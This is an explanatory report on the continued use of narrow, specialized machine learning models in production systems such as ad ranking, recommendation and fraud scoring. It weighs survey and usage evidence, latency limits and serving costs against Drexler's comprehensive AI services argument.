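# The persistence of narrow, specialized machine learning in production systems

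## Narrow models, general models and the services picture

Much of the machine learning that people encounter every day can do only one job, such as ranking a list, predicting a click, scoring a payment or estimating a time. Chatbots and coding agents, which can attempt almost any task a user describes, have drawn most of the public attention in recent years, but a good deal of commerce still relies on the older, narrow systems.

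Someone ordering dinner on her phone sees an advertisement for a restaurant on Instagram because a model at Meta, Instagram's owner, estimated how likely she was to click on it, and that estimate counted in an auction among advertisers. When she opens Uber Eats, ranking models suggest restaurants and dishes based on her past orders and what she has done in the app so far. If she types "noodles", a search model orders the results. When she pays, another model scores the payment for fraud, and yet another forecasts when the food will arrive but cannot write a message apologizing if it is late. Uber's *Scaling Michelangelo*, an engineering post about the company's in-house machine learning platform, reports hundreds of predictions each time a customer opens the app. By 2024, according to Uber's *From Predictive to Generative AI*, the platform had more than 5,000 models in production and made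 10 million predictions a second at peak.

### Basic vocabulary

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters from examples. For example, engineers feed in past payments with known outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. Inference means running the finished model on a new input, such as a payment a customer is making now. A company pays for training once per version and for inference at every request, so the two costs affect a service with millions of users very differently.

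Pretraining is a long first round of training on a large body of data, usually on a task that needs no human labels, such as predicting the next word of a text. Fine-tuning is a shorter second round, on a smaller data set, that adapts the pretrained model to a particular job. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an item, a text, an image or a user. Similar things get similar lists, and other models can take the lists as input.

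An online A/B test assigns live traffic at random to two or more systems, typically the existing one and a candidate, and compares the outcomes. Companies value these tests because a model that predicts better on stored data may still not increase sales.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

People call a model narrow because it does few tasks, because it learned from one kind of data, or because it is small. For a long time, they had no need to distinguish these meanings. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Robin Sloan, who lists landmark systems from the Mark I Perceptron to AlphaGo and AlphaFold and observes that their makers trained each one for a particular purpose. Language models were different because training at scale on text produced a general ability. Since then, a model that is narrow in one sense has not always been narrow in the others.

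Advertising models can be very large and still do a narrow task. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) describes the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM, which predicts clicks and conversions (the purchases or sign-ups that advertisers want). Meta trains it on several thousand of the latest graphics processors. GEM has trillions of parameters in its embedding tables and billions more in the rest of the network. The parameter count somewhat overstates how much computation the model does, because an embedding table works like a directory and each prediction looks up only a few of its rows. But the computation is still heavy. Meta (2026) reports that a related ad-ranking model, live on Instagram since late 2025, uses on the order of 10 billion operations per token (the unit in which language models process text), which it says matches the computation of top language models.

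The breadth of a model's training data can also differ from the breadth of its tasks. A translation system may learn from text on all kinds of subjects and still only translate. A model trained only on payment records might be used for detecting fraud, making credit decisions and predicting which customers will leave.

European regulators ran into the same difficulty when they had to decide which models the EU's AI Act would treat as general-purpose. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is presumed to count if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model of one billion parameters on a large amount of data. A model trained with ten times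 as much computation is still excluded if it was trained only to transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather. A model below the threshold is included if it is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The Commission calls training computation an imperfect proxy, and it classifies a model by its range of tasks when the two criteria conflict.

It makes sense to follow the Commission there and sort models mainly by what they can do, then by the range of their data, without considering size. This gives three classes. A task-specific model produces one kind of output for one job, such as a fraud score. A domain foundation model is a large model pretrained on one kind of data, such as payments or ad clicks, and adapted to many tasks within that domain. Both are narrow models. A general-purpose model, usually a large language model or one that also handles images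 and sound, can follow instructions for tasks in many unrelated domains.

Some cases are borderline. If a company fine-tunes a small language model to output only a category for each customer complaint, the result is a task-specific model, regardless of what it was built from. If the company instead prompts a commercial chatbot model to categorize each complaint, it is using a general-purpose model for a narrow job. The customer would notice no difference, but the distinction is important for what follows.

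### Drexler's services picture

The persistence of narrow models bears on an older theoretical argument about where AI is heading. Writers on advanced AI, notably Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), had often pictured it as an agent, a system that pursues goals in the world and might rewrite itself to become more capable. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed starting instead from the research and development that produces AI systems and the tasks they perform for people. He calls these tasks services, and in a 2018 talk with the same title he described a service as something done "in bounded time with bounded resources".

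Drexler's favorite example is translation. A translation system improves with knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives, so a superb one might hold more knowledge than any person. It would still only turn one string of characters into another, and its work would end when the output was complete. On this view, high ability and broad knowledge do not by themselves make a system an agent. Drexler does count a self-driving car as an agent, because it plans and acts. He treats agents as "a class of service-providing products", useful for some jobs and unnecessary for others.

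General intelligence then belongs to the whole collection of services. Drexler pictures the possible tasks as a space and the services as tiles that cover it. A request that lands on a tile goes to the matching service, while one that lands in a gap goes to a slower, more resource-intensive layer of systems that can train a new model on demand. Behind that layer, AI research systems search for suitable architectures, training methods and data. He calls the result "comprehensive AI services", with "comprehensive" playing the role of "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

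The argument depends mostly on the research layer. AI research consists of tasks such as designing a network, choosing training settings, and testing and monitoring the product. By 2018, as Drexler told his audience, automated methods already outperformed human designers at some of these tasks. If AI takes over more of them, progress speeds up and each advance helps to produce the next. This improvement is recursive, but it happens across a body of technology, so no single system has to modify itself. The product also does not need to contain the tools that made it. A translation service has no use for AI development tools, and a stable product is easier to test before release.

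### Deployment and development

Two claims are tangled together here, and evidence for one can easily pass as evidence for the other.

The weaker claim is about deployment. Drexler wrote in 2019 that companies were then using AI mostly as services such as translation, image recognition and search, with many more "buried within other services". This is hard to dispute, partly because nearly anything a useful system does for someone counts as a service.

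The stronger claim concerns development. Drexler argues that AI can climb to a superintelligent level by the steady addition and improvement of services, and that self-modifying general agents would offer "no compelling value" along the way. He did not predict that nobody would build them. He thought somebody probably would, unless others actively prevented it, but expected them to arrive in a world already well supplied with high-level services. (Whether such a world would be safer is a separate dispute.)

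A fraud model running in 2026 is evidence about how AI is deployed, but very weak evidence about how advanced AI is developed, since nobody expected fraud scoring to lead there. Better evidence about development comes from how new abilities have emerged, and since 2019 that evidence has fit the original report poorly. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after the report appeared. In 2023, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, whereas a single general technology now translated, summarized, wrote code and answered medical questions. He had also argued that packing broad abilities into one agent would hide complexity without removing it. He now wrote that language models undercut that argument "significantly (but not decisively)", and that general agents might be easier to develop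 than he had thought.

He nonetheless held that the abstract model fitted the facts quite well, because developers fine-tune and prompt general models into focused roles. As he put it, "Generality facilitates specialization." This seems right, but it weakens the connection between the services picture and narrow models. If one language model does ten bounded jobs under ten sets of instructions, the services picture still holds without any narrow models. The persistence of narrow models could support the more specific expectation of 2019, that different services would run on different systems.

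The same caution applies to Drexler's more recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he writes that compound systems with many components "have become dominant". He supports this in a footnote with a weaker 2024 statement from Berkeley AI Research that state-of-the-art results increasingly come from such systems. The components of a compound system may also all be calls to the same general-purpose model.

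### Vindication or shrinking remnant

The narrow models still in production may support Drexler's 2019 expectation that specialized systems would continue to suit these jobs better as general models improved. Or they may be a shrinking group left over from a time when general models were too weak or too expensive, in which case companies will retire them as general models get better and cheaper.

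*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 critique, makes the economic case for the remnant reading. It argues that the 2019 report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS) left out foundation models, which are pretrained once on broad data and then adapted to many uses. Suppose that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. For a single task, the two routes cost the same. For 100 tasks, separate development costs $100 trillion and the general route about $1.1 trillion. The figures are invented, but the argument holds whenever most of the cost can be shared, because it makes little sense to pay that cost again for every task.

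The argument depends on the general model's knowledge carrying over to the task. It clearly does for translation, but this is much less obvious for scoring card payments from a bank's own records, which were never part of the general model's training. The critique also leaves room for specialized models for a different reason. General models cost more to run, so a company that has adapted one to a task will want to compress it as much as it can while keeping performance acceptable. A translation model could shrink a lot, while a system doing the work of a chief executive might need to stay as general as possible. This would produce many narrow models derived from a few general ones, which partly supports both readings.

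The readings lead to different predictions. If the vindication reading is right, engineers with full access to the best general models should keep building new narrow ones, and general models should contribute to production mostly by helping with that work. Cheaper general models might even lead to more narrow ones by reducing the cost of building them. If the remnant reading is right, new products should start out on general-purpose models. Old narrow models should disappear when teams would have had to rebuild them anyway, and those that remain should be mostly where regulation, old hardware or inertia slows change.

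Counting the models in production on a given day cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because a large installed base is consistent with both. Cases in which a well-equipped team rebuilt a system with a free choice of methods are much better evidence. For example, Meta develops large language models but still used thousands of processors for a model that only handles ads. This favors vindication, but only for one domain at one unusually rich company.

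### Four outcomes for a deployed model

Reports that "foundation models" have arrived in some industry often leave unclear what has happened to the models already there. There are four possibilities.

| Outcome | What happens | What answers the live request afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The company keeps its narrow model, with routine retraining and upgrades | The same kind of narrow model |
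| Consolidation | The company merges several task-specific models into one domain foundation model | A narrow model with a wider job |
| Supply | A general-purpose or domain foundation model provides labels, input features or code for a narrow model | The narrow model |
| Replacement | A general-purpose model takes over the task | The general-purpose model |

Only replacement takes the task away from narrow models, so the remnant reading depends on replacement becoming more common. Consolidation is harder to place. It reduces the number of models, which counts against a picture of countless small models, but the merged model still works only within its domain. Supply fits the vindication reading for as long as it lasts, though a defender of the remnant reading can reply that a company that already trusts a general model to label its data may one day let that model answer requests directly,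 once the price is low enough. "No change" is the weakest evidence of the four, because an outside observer cannot tell whether a company is satisfied with its narrow model or has neglected it.

Meta's GEM is a foundation model for advertising that supports other narrow models. When Meta (2025) introduced GEM, it described the model as passing on what it learns to the company's other ad models, which improves their ability to choose relevant ads. The label "foundation model" can mislead here because it suggests that a general-purpose model has taken over the task, when GEM is itself specialized for advertising.

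## How much deployed machine learning is narrow

Most deployed machine learning is very probably narrow if measured by the number of models or predictions. This is no longer clear if it is measured by money spent or by the number of organizations that report using each kind, and general-purpose models are ahead on some counts. People who disagree about whether narrow models still dominate are often counting different things.

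### One company, several answers

A hypothetical online retailer with a million visits and 50,000 orders a day shows how far the measures can diverge. It runs 50 narrow models, which rank products, score payments and forecast demand. It also runs three applications built on general-purpose models: a customer service chatbot, a writing assistant for 4,000 office staff and coding agents for 500 engineers.

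Each of the million daily visitors opens five ranked pages, and the ranking model scores 100 products for each page, which makes 500 million scores a day. The fraud model adds 50,000 scores, and the nightly demand forecast adds 200,000 predictions, one for each product in the catalogue. The general-purpose models give 240,000 responses a day.

Computing for the narrow models costs $0.9 million a year, while the general-purpose models cost $11.1 million. The coding agents account for $9 million of that, at $1,500 per engineer per month, and the assistant and chatbot account for the rest.

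If scoring one product takes 20 million arithmetic operations, a single language model response can take as much computation as scoring 50 million products. A language model uses roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10¹⁵ operations for a response that involves 5,000 tokens.

| Measure | Narrow models | General-purpose models | Narrow share |
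|---|---|---|---|
| Models or applications in production | 50 | 3 | 94% |
| Predictions per day, counting every product scored | 500 million | 240,000 | over 99.9% |
| Requests per day, counting each ranked page once | 5.25 million | 240,000 | 96% |
| Operations per day | 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | under 0.01% |
| Annual bills for computing and licenses | $0.9 million | $11.1 million | 7.5% |
| Answers to "do you use this type of AI?" | yes | yes | half |

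Several of these numbers depend heavily on what is counted and which company is chosen. If the retailer merged twelve ranking models into one, its count of narrow models would fall from 50 to 39, even though they did the same work. If it included the salaries of the 20 people who maintain the narrow models, at $200,000 each, the narrow share of spending would rise from 7.5% to about 31%. The computation row would be very different for a company like Meta, whose ad models are very large.

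Revenue from narrow models is even harder to measure. An online A/B test might show that the retailer would lose 4% of its sales, or about $73 million a year, without personalized ranking. That is far more than it spends on AI of any kind, but its accountants book the money as retail sales, while the companies that sell it chatbots and coding agents book their fees as AI revenue. Published figures for "AI revenue" are therefore weighted heavily towards general-purpose models.

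### What real data exist

Only the companies themselves know how many models they run, and those that publish a number, such as Uber with 5,000, tend to have a large one they want to publicize. Medical regulators list the AI devices they authorize, but most industries have no such register.

Figures for predictions per day come from the same kind of engineering post. Uber's peak rate of 10 million predictions a second gives a sense of scale. If a billion people each sent ten messages a day to a chatbot, Uber's platform at its peak rate would take 17 minutes to make as many predictions as the chatbot made replies. A language model makes a separate prediction for every token, so at 300 tokens per reply, matching the chatbot's predictions would take Uber about three and a half days. Since this compares one company with hypothetical chatbot traffic for the whole world, narrow models probably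 still make most predictions. However, that majority is less meaningful than it seems, because the count gives a product score the same weight as one token of a legal memo.

The most complete public series on money in AI covers investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts global private investment in AI companies at $344.7 billion in 2025, of which generative AI companies received $170.9 billion. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and surveys usually contrast it with predictive AI, which outputs a score, category or forecast. This distinction only approximately matches the one between general-purpose and narrow models. The investment figures cover financing for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million, so they leave out what a bank or retailer spends on its own fraud and ranking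 models, which skews them towards generative AI. The other half of the investment doesn't measure narrow models either, since it includes every AI company not classed as generative.

Technical traces such as software downloads have their own biases. Automated systems make most downloads of tree libraries and small text models, since a company's servers may fetch the same library each time engineers rebuild a program. Commercial language models run on their suppliers' computers, so users don't download them. Download counts therefore overstate the share of narrow models. Measuring how AI accelerators (chips such as graphics processors) are divided between ranking and language models would understate it, because many small predictive models run on ordinary processors. Companies also seldom publish that division.

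Cloud vendors' decisions to withdraw ready-made narrow services, such as anomaly detection or forecasting, need the same care, because their significance depends on what the vendor recommends instead. If it recommends a language model, that is evidence that language models are replacing narrow ones. If it recommends a tool for training custom models, a narrow model still does the task, but customers now train it themselves.

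### What organizations report

Surveys of organizations are the most plentiful evidence, and the least favorable to the idea that narrow models dominate.

The best recent official figures that separate narrow machine learning from other kinds of AI come from Britain. *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026), a bulletin from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), reports that 29% of businesses used at least one type of AI in June 2026. The most common type was "text generation using large language models", at 17%. Among businesses with ten or more employees, 18% used large language models, 16% used AI to create visual content, 12% used machine learning to process data and 6% used it to process images. ONS labels these statistics as still in development and advises caution.

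A survey for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) found a wider gap. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* reports that 85% of businesses using AI used it for "natural language processing and text generation". That category could include older text classifiers, but DSIT attributes the high figure to off-the-shelf generative tools. According to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research Report*, interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 and asked for the person responsible for technology, so the survey would have missed employees who use chatbots without telling anyone.

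Surveys that ask businesses whether they use AI can miss narrow models that other companies run for them. A bakery that takes card payments depends on fraud models at its bank and payment processor, but its owner would probably say the business does not use AI. One such model may serve millions of businesses without any of them reporting it.

Small changes in survey wording can also reverse the order. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks businesses about a list of technologies, which is reproduced in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. The list has separate items for "Machine learning (e.g. deep learning) for data analysis", analyzing written language, and generating it. In the 2025 results, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, about 12% of companies used AI for text mining, 10% to generate images, video or audio, and 9% to generate text, speech or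 code. The leading category does little to distinguish narrow systems from general ones, because a company that trained its own complaint classifier and one that pastes complaints into a chatbot could both tick text mining.

The Central Statistics Office's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 10.8% of Irish enterprises used AI for what it labels "data mining" in 2025, compared with 9.3% for generating language. Data mining was the most common use overall and among small, medium and large enterprises.

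The AI technologies that companies use vary with company size. IO+'s *AI usage soars in European companies* (2025) reports that, in Eurostat's 2024 data, machine learning for data analysis was the second most common AI technology in large companies, while generating text or speech was second in small and medium ones. A likely reason is that training a model requires data and specialists that a chatbot subscription does not. But most companies are small, and a survey that counts companies gives a firm of ten people the same weight as a bank with thousands of models.

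Surveys of larger organizations avoid some of this, but vendors often pay for them. Domino Data Lab's *Survey reveals AI's real-world priorities* (2024) is the source of the claim that 53% of companies are putting predictive AI into production, against 49% for generative AI. The figures, published in August 2024, come from a survey of 278 AI leaders that Domino commissioned from the research firm BARC. Domino sells a platform for building and running both kinds of model. The four-point gap amounts to about 11 respondents, and 41% said they had projects in production that combined the two. The survey is reasonable evidence that the two kinds were about equally common among such companies in 2024, but it is too old to support a claim about 2026. Domino announced BARC's latest survey for it, of 639 senior AI leaders in April 2026, in *AI ROI Fails to Outpace Spend for 57% of Enterprises* (2026),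 which focused on agents, governance and returns and did not repeat the comparison.

*Lessons From the Leading Edge* (Adrian and Rogers, 2025) reports another BARC survey, of 421 respondents around the world, sponsored by the data-monitoring company Bigeye. Asked which uses their organization had deployed, 51% named document analysis, 36% content creation and 33% chatbots or assistants. On a separate list of specialized uses, 32% named fraud detection, 31% predictive maintenance (forecasting when a machine will fail) and 30% price optimization. Respondents did not name the type of model behind each use, but three years after ChatGPT's release, fraud detection and predictive maintenance were about as widespread as chatbots.

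Other surveys report figures for AI overall and for generative AI, but not for predictive models. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of surveyed organizations used AI in 2025 and 70% used generative AI in at least one business function. *Generative and Agentic AI in 2026*, by the analysts Suer and Lett, gives much lower figures for the end of 2025, with generative AI in production at 34% of organizations and AI of every kind, including machine learning, at below 50%. These totals are so far apart that who was surveyed and how use was defined probably matter more than a difference of a few points between predictive and generative AI.

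### The 77% figure for science

Another statistic seems to show that narrow methods are by far the most common. In a guest post for the newsletter Turing Post, the technology site Marktechpost reported that 77% of machine learning uses in scientific research rely on traditional techniques and about 23% on neural networks. The 77% combines a 47% share for "classical" methods, such as random forests (which average many decision trees), with the share for boosted trees such as XGBoost, in which each small tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

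Marktechpost's *India Emerges as a Global Leader in Machine Learning–Enabled Scientific Research* (2025) describes the sample as more than 5,000 "ML-relevant" articles published in the Nature family of journals between January and September 2025. Stanford HAI counts about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences that year, so the sample is fairly small, and it comes from one publisher.

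The classification is also doubtful. Marktechpost counts workflows in Scikit-learn, a programming library, as classical, but researchers who train neural networks often use it to split their data and score their results. Papers also tend to use several methods. Among the 1,306 papers that used boosted trees and similar ensembles, the shares for individual tools add up to 156%. Marktechpost does not explain how it turned overlapping uses into percentages that add up to 100.

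Even an accurate count of classical and neural models would not measure how many are narrow, because those are types of algorithm and a neural network can be as narrow as a decision tree. U-Net, which Marktechpost calls the workhorse of medical image segmentation, is a neural network that outlines structures in images. Many of the models in the 23% are probably task-specific too, so 77% may well underestimate the narrow share in these papers. The figure has little value as an estimate for production systems, since a model in a paper may run only a few times.

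### A smaller share of a larger total

Narrow models can lose share while growing in number, as US government records show. Federal agencies have to list their uses of AI every year, and *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, compared the lists of 11 agencies. Total uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative uses rose from 32 to 282. By subtraction, all other uses fell from 94% of the total to 75%, but their number grew by more than half, from 539 to 828.

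GAO selected agencies that had publicly reported generative AI uses in 2023 or 2024, which probably exaggerates the fall in share. The rise in number may also be exaggerated, because agencies now report more thoroughly. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives an extreme example from the following year, when NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425. NASA attributed the jump to changed reporting rather than a major change in what it was doing. Many listed uses are also not yet in service. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the 2025 uses with a known stage were pilots or at an earlier stage.

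The 2025 inventories also lean towards specialized uses because agencies can report some common uses just once. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets an agency do this however many of its offices have the use. These common uses include drafting documents, summarizing reports and generating code. An OMB official said at an event covered by FedScoop that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Such a chatbot may add no more entries to an agency's inventory than a model that one office uses to sort forms.

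Business evidence also points to growth in both generative and non-generative AI. Private investment in non-generative AI companies was about $174 billion in 2025, more than all private AI investment in 2024, even though the generative share rose sharply. Adrian and Rogers report that in BARC's surveys, fraud detection rose from 24% of respondents in 2024 to 32% in 2025, and predictive maintenance from 20% to 31%. Recommendation engines fell from 19% to 14%. Two tools for building predictive models, automated training software and shared stores of input data, also declined slightly. BARC questioned different people each year, so the smaller changes may be noise.

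In Britain, much of the growth seems to come from businesses that are new to AI. While adoption nearly tripled, the average number of AI types per adopter rose only from 1.4 to 1.6, according to The Next Web's report on the ONS data. When a company's first use of AI is a chatbot subscription, the share of AI users with narrow systems falls, even if no company has stopped using one.

There is little direct evidence of narrow models being switched off. FedScoop reports that about 9% of the uses in the 2025 federal inventory had been retired, but OMB's form has no field for the reason. A use may have been retired because a chatbot replaced it, the contract ended, or the system never worked.

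General-purpose models may lead companies to build fewer new narrow models before they replace existing ones. Rama Ramakrishnan, a professor quoted in MIT Sloan's *Machine learning and generative AI*, sees no great urgency to replace a working fraud model and thinks the real decisions will come with new uses. A company once had to train a model to find reports of defects in its product reviews. Ramakrishnan now advises companies to try generative AI first for everyday text like this. If they follow that advice, the number of narrow models in production can stay the same or even grow for years while general-purpose models take most of the new work with text.

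## Response time and serving cost

A general-purpose model can be accurate enough for a job but still unusable because its answers arrive too late or cost too much. Ramakrishnan's advice to try generative AI first suits product reviews partly because nobody has to wait for the result. An app that fills a feed while the user waits has much less time, and may have to score thousands of items for each user.

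### Measuring speed and capacity

Latency is the time between a request and its answer. It varies between requests, so engineers usually set limits on the slow end of the range, known as tail latency. P95 is the time within which 95% of requests finish, and P99 is the time within which 99% do. If a page has to wait for 20 independent services, each of which exceeds its P99 once in a hundred requests, about 18% of page loads will wait for at least one slow answer.

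*From Sessions to Serving* (2026) reports that one production content recommender must respond within 100 milliseconds at P95 and 200 at P99, of which the model may use at most 50. General-purpose models are far too slow for such a budget if an app calls them directly. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) timed GPT-6 Sol, a mid-priced OpenAI model, as it reordered lists of recommendations. The median time was 1.27 to 1.55 seconds for 20 candidates and 6.38 to 9.02 seconds for the longest lists. Conventional recommendation models generally ranked less well but were much faster.

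Those timings include the network and the provider's own processing, but others do not. *DuoLM* (2026), for example, counts queuing and model execution but leaves out long-distance network transfer and the search for candidates, so its reported times would be shorter than those a customer experiences.

Throughput is the number of requests a system completes per second. Raising it can increase latency. A server that collects requests for half a second and processes them together may complete more of them, but every user waits longer. Utilization is the share of a chip's capacity that a job uses. *RankMixer* (2025), which describes ranking models for the Chinese video app Douyin, calculates it as the arithmetic a model performs divided by the arithmetic the hardware could theoretically have performed.

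### Why writing is slower than reading

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A forward pass is one run of an input through the network, and its cost follows the rule behind the earlier estimate of the retailer's computation:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those count as active. This count excludes the computation that relates tokens to one another, which becomes significant for long inputs.

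Arithmetic is often not the bottleneck, however. A model can read all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it has to write its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token it writes, the chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory again. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token in the simplest case, a model on one chip with a short input, as the larger of two quantities:

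- bytes of parameters ÷ memory bandwidth
- 2 × parameters × requests processed together ÷ operations per second

A model with 100 billion one-byte parameters, all active, might run on a chip that reads 5 terabytes and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. For a single user, the chip would take 20 milliseconds per token to fetch the parameters and 0.2 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. A 300-token answer would therefore take six seconds, and the chip's arithmetic units would be idle for 99% of that time.

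Batching, which means processing several users' requests together, uses the idle capacity. In this example, 100 requests can share each fetch without slowing one another down, which cuts the cost per token a hundredfold. Beyond 100, arithmetic becomes the limit and every request takes longer. Real systems save less because each request also has its own stored context to fetch. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) describes a batch of 64 that used 80% of a chip's memory bandwidth but only 12% of its arithmetic capacity.

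A company can also split a model across more chips so that each fetches less data. But the chips then have to exchange results, and Erdil shows that beyond a certain number of chips, this communication slows the answer. In his simplified model, the fastest arrangement costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest.

Memory bandwidth is less of an obstacle if a task needs only a score, since the model reads a prompt and writes almost nothing. Reasoning models lose much of that advantage. Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that these models write a long series of intermediate thoughts before the user sees the first word.

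### A feed with 100,000 requests a second

A hypothetical feed that receives 100,000 requests a second and scores 1,000 candidates for each must compute 100 million scores a second. A small ranking model that uses 10 million operations per score then needs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Such models tend to use hardware poorly, so an accelerator might deliver 10¹⁴ effective operations a second for the ranker, compared with 5 × 10¹⁴ for a language model. At that rate, ten accelerators are enough for the ranker.

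| What the system runs | Operations per second | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Small ranker, once per candidate | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| 100-billion-parameter model, 500 tokens per candidate | 10²² | 20 million |
| 1-billion-parameter model, 500 tokens per candidate | 10²⁰ | 200,000 |
| 100-billion-parameter model, 1,000 tokens once per request | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 40,000 |
| 1-billion-parameter model, 1,000 tokens once per request | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 400 |

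Twenty million accelerators is more than the world had in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that total at the equivalent of 16 million Nvidia H100s. A model a hundred times smaller would still need 200,000 accelerators. Running the model once per request cuts the number by another factor of 500, because the model then reads 1,000 tokens per request instead of 500,000. With both changes, the feed needs 400 accelerators, which a large company could easily afford.

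A single pass of the model is enough for 1,000 candidates if the model turns the user's history into an embedding and the system compares it with stored embeddings of the items. With 256 numbers per embedding, each comparison takes only about 500 operations. *LRanker* (2026) uses a version of this method, in which the language model processes stored summaries of groups of candidates. It took 20 milliseconds per query in a laboratory test, while a model that processed every candidate in full took over 21 minutes. However, the language model never processes an item's text alongside the user's history, so it may miss a match that a close reading would find.

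### When a narrow model pays for itself

For less extreme workloads, the choice depends on how a general-purpose model's price per call compares with the fixed cost of a narrow model. Let *n* be the number of calls a year, *p* the general model's price per call, *c* the narrow model's serving cost per call, and *F* the extra yearly cost of building and maintaining the narrow model. The narrow model is cheaper when

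*n* > *F* ÷ (*p* − *c*)

and never cheaper if *c* is as high as *p*. Most of *F* is usually staff time.

OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its model for simple, high-volume jobs (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). GPT-6 Sol costs $2 and $10. A million calls that each read 1,000 tokens and write 10 therefore cost $105 on Luna and $2,100 on Sol. Suppose a narrow model costs $300,000 a year for one and a half engineers, plus $5 per million calls.

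| Yearly cost | 10,000 calls a day | 100 million calls a day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $380 | $3.8 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | $7,700 | $77 million |
| Narrow model | $300,000 | $480,000 |

The narrow model becomes cheaper than Sol at about 390,000 calls a day and cheaper than Luna at about 8.2 million. Few organizations have a single task with that much traffic, so cost alone is now a poor reason to build a narrow model if Luna does the job well enough. The hypothetical retailer with 50,000 orders a day could have Luna score every payment for less than $2,000 a year, so it would need a reason other than cost to keep a separate fraud model. For the large feed, by contrast, the input alone would cost about $158 billion a year if Luna read 500 tokens for each candidate.

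The result depends heavily on how much the general model writes. If Luna wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, a call would cost nearly six times as much and the break-even point would fall to about 1.4 million calls a day. The extra reasoning doesn't always help much. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) found that training translation models to reason before answering improved them only marginally.

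### Ways to relax the limits

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, so the chip fetches less data and can often do arithmetic faster. The Chinese video company Kuaishou applied it to OneRec-V2, a recommender with about 4 billion parameters in its main network, of which 0.5 billion are active per token. *Quantized Inference for OneRec-V2* (Su, Luo et al., 2026) reports that moving the heaviest calculations from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, along with other changes, cut average latency from 139 to 70 milliseconds and raised throughput by 92%. Quantization contributed 42 percentage points of the throughput gain, new serving infrastructure 27, and faster versions of individual operations 23.

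A week of online A/B tests showed no consistent loss of quality. Watch time rose by 0.044% in the main app and fell by 0.157% in its Lite version, but Su and colleagues give no margins of error, so a small loss remains possible.

Older ranking models benefit less from quantization. The parameters of the one Su and colleagues examined had a variance of around 10⁷, compared with about 0.1 in a language model, and rounding does more damage when values are so widely spread. These models also spend much of their time on memory access, which faster arithmetic doesn't speed up. OneRec-V2 is also a narrow model, but its design is close enough to a language model's that Kuaishou could use the same technique.

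When many prompts begin with the same text, the provider can cache the intermediate results for that text instead of recomputing them. Under OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.6 and later models, quoted by Willison, a customer pays 25% extra to store a passage and gets 90% off each time it is reused. Caching helps coding agents a lot because they resend the whole conversation at every step. It does little for recommendation, where most of the prompt changes with the user and the candidate items. *RcLLM* (2026) found that ordinary caching removed only a negligible part of the computation there. Its method, which also reuses stored results for text in the middle of prompts, cut the 99th-percentile time to the first token by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8.

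Precomputation means running the expensive model before the user asks for anything. The content recommender with the 50-millisecond limit runs its language model shortly after a user does something new and stores the resulting embedding. When the user next requests recommendations, a smaller model looks up that embedding. The system updates embeddings this often because a user's interests can shift within minutes, although a daily update would be simpler. *An LLM-powered Agentic Recommendation System for Connected TV Content Discovery* (2026) describes a television home screen that has to appear within hundreds of milliseconds. The language model runs after the screen has loaded and prepares results for later visits.

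*LLaTTE* (2026) reports that Facebook ranks ads with a compact model, using user embeddings that a large model prepares in the background. Together, the two models raised conversions on Facebook Feed and Reels by 4.3% in A/B tests, with no measurable change in P99 latency.

A system can also hide part of the delay within a request. In *RankGR* (2026), the language model takes 60 milliseconds and runs in parallel with other steps, which give it more than 100 milliseconds to finish.

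Precomputation depends on knowing the important inputs in advance, which is possible for a user's history or a catalogue's text but not for the amount and destination of a card payment. Precomputation also leaves the final decision with the fast model, so it usually falls under supply among the four outcomes.

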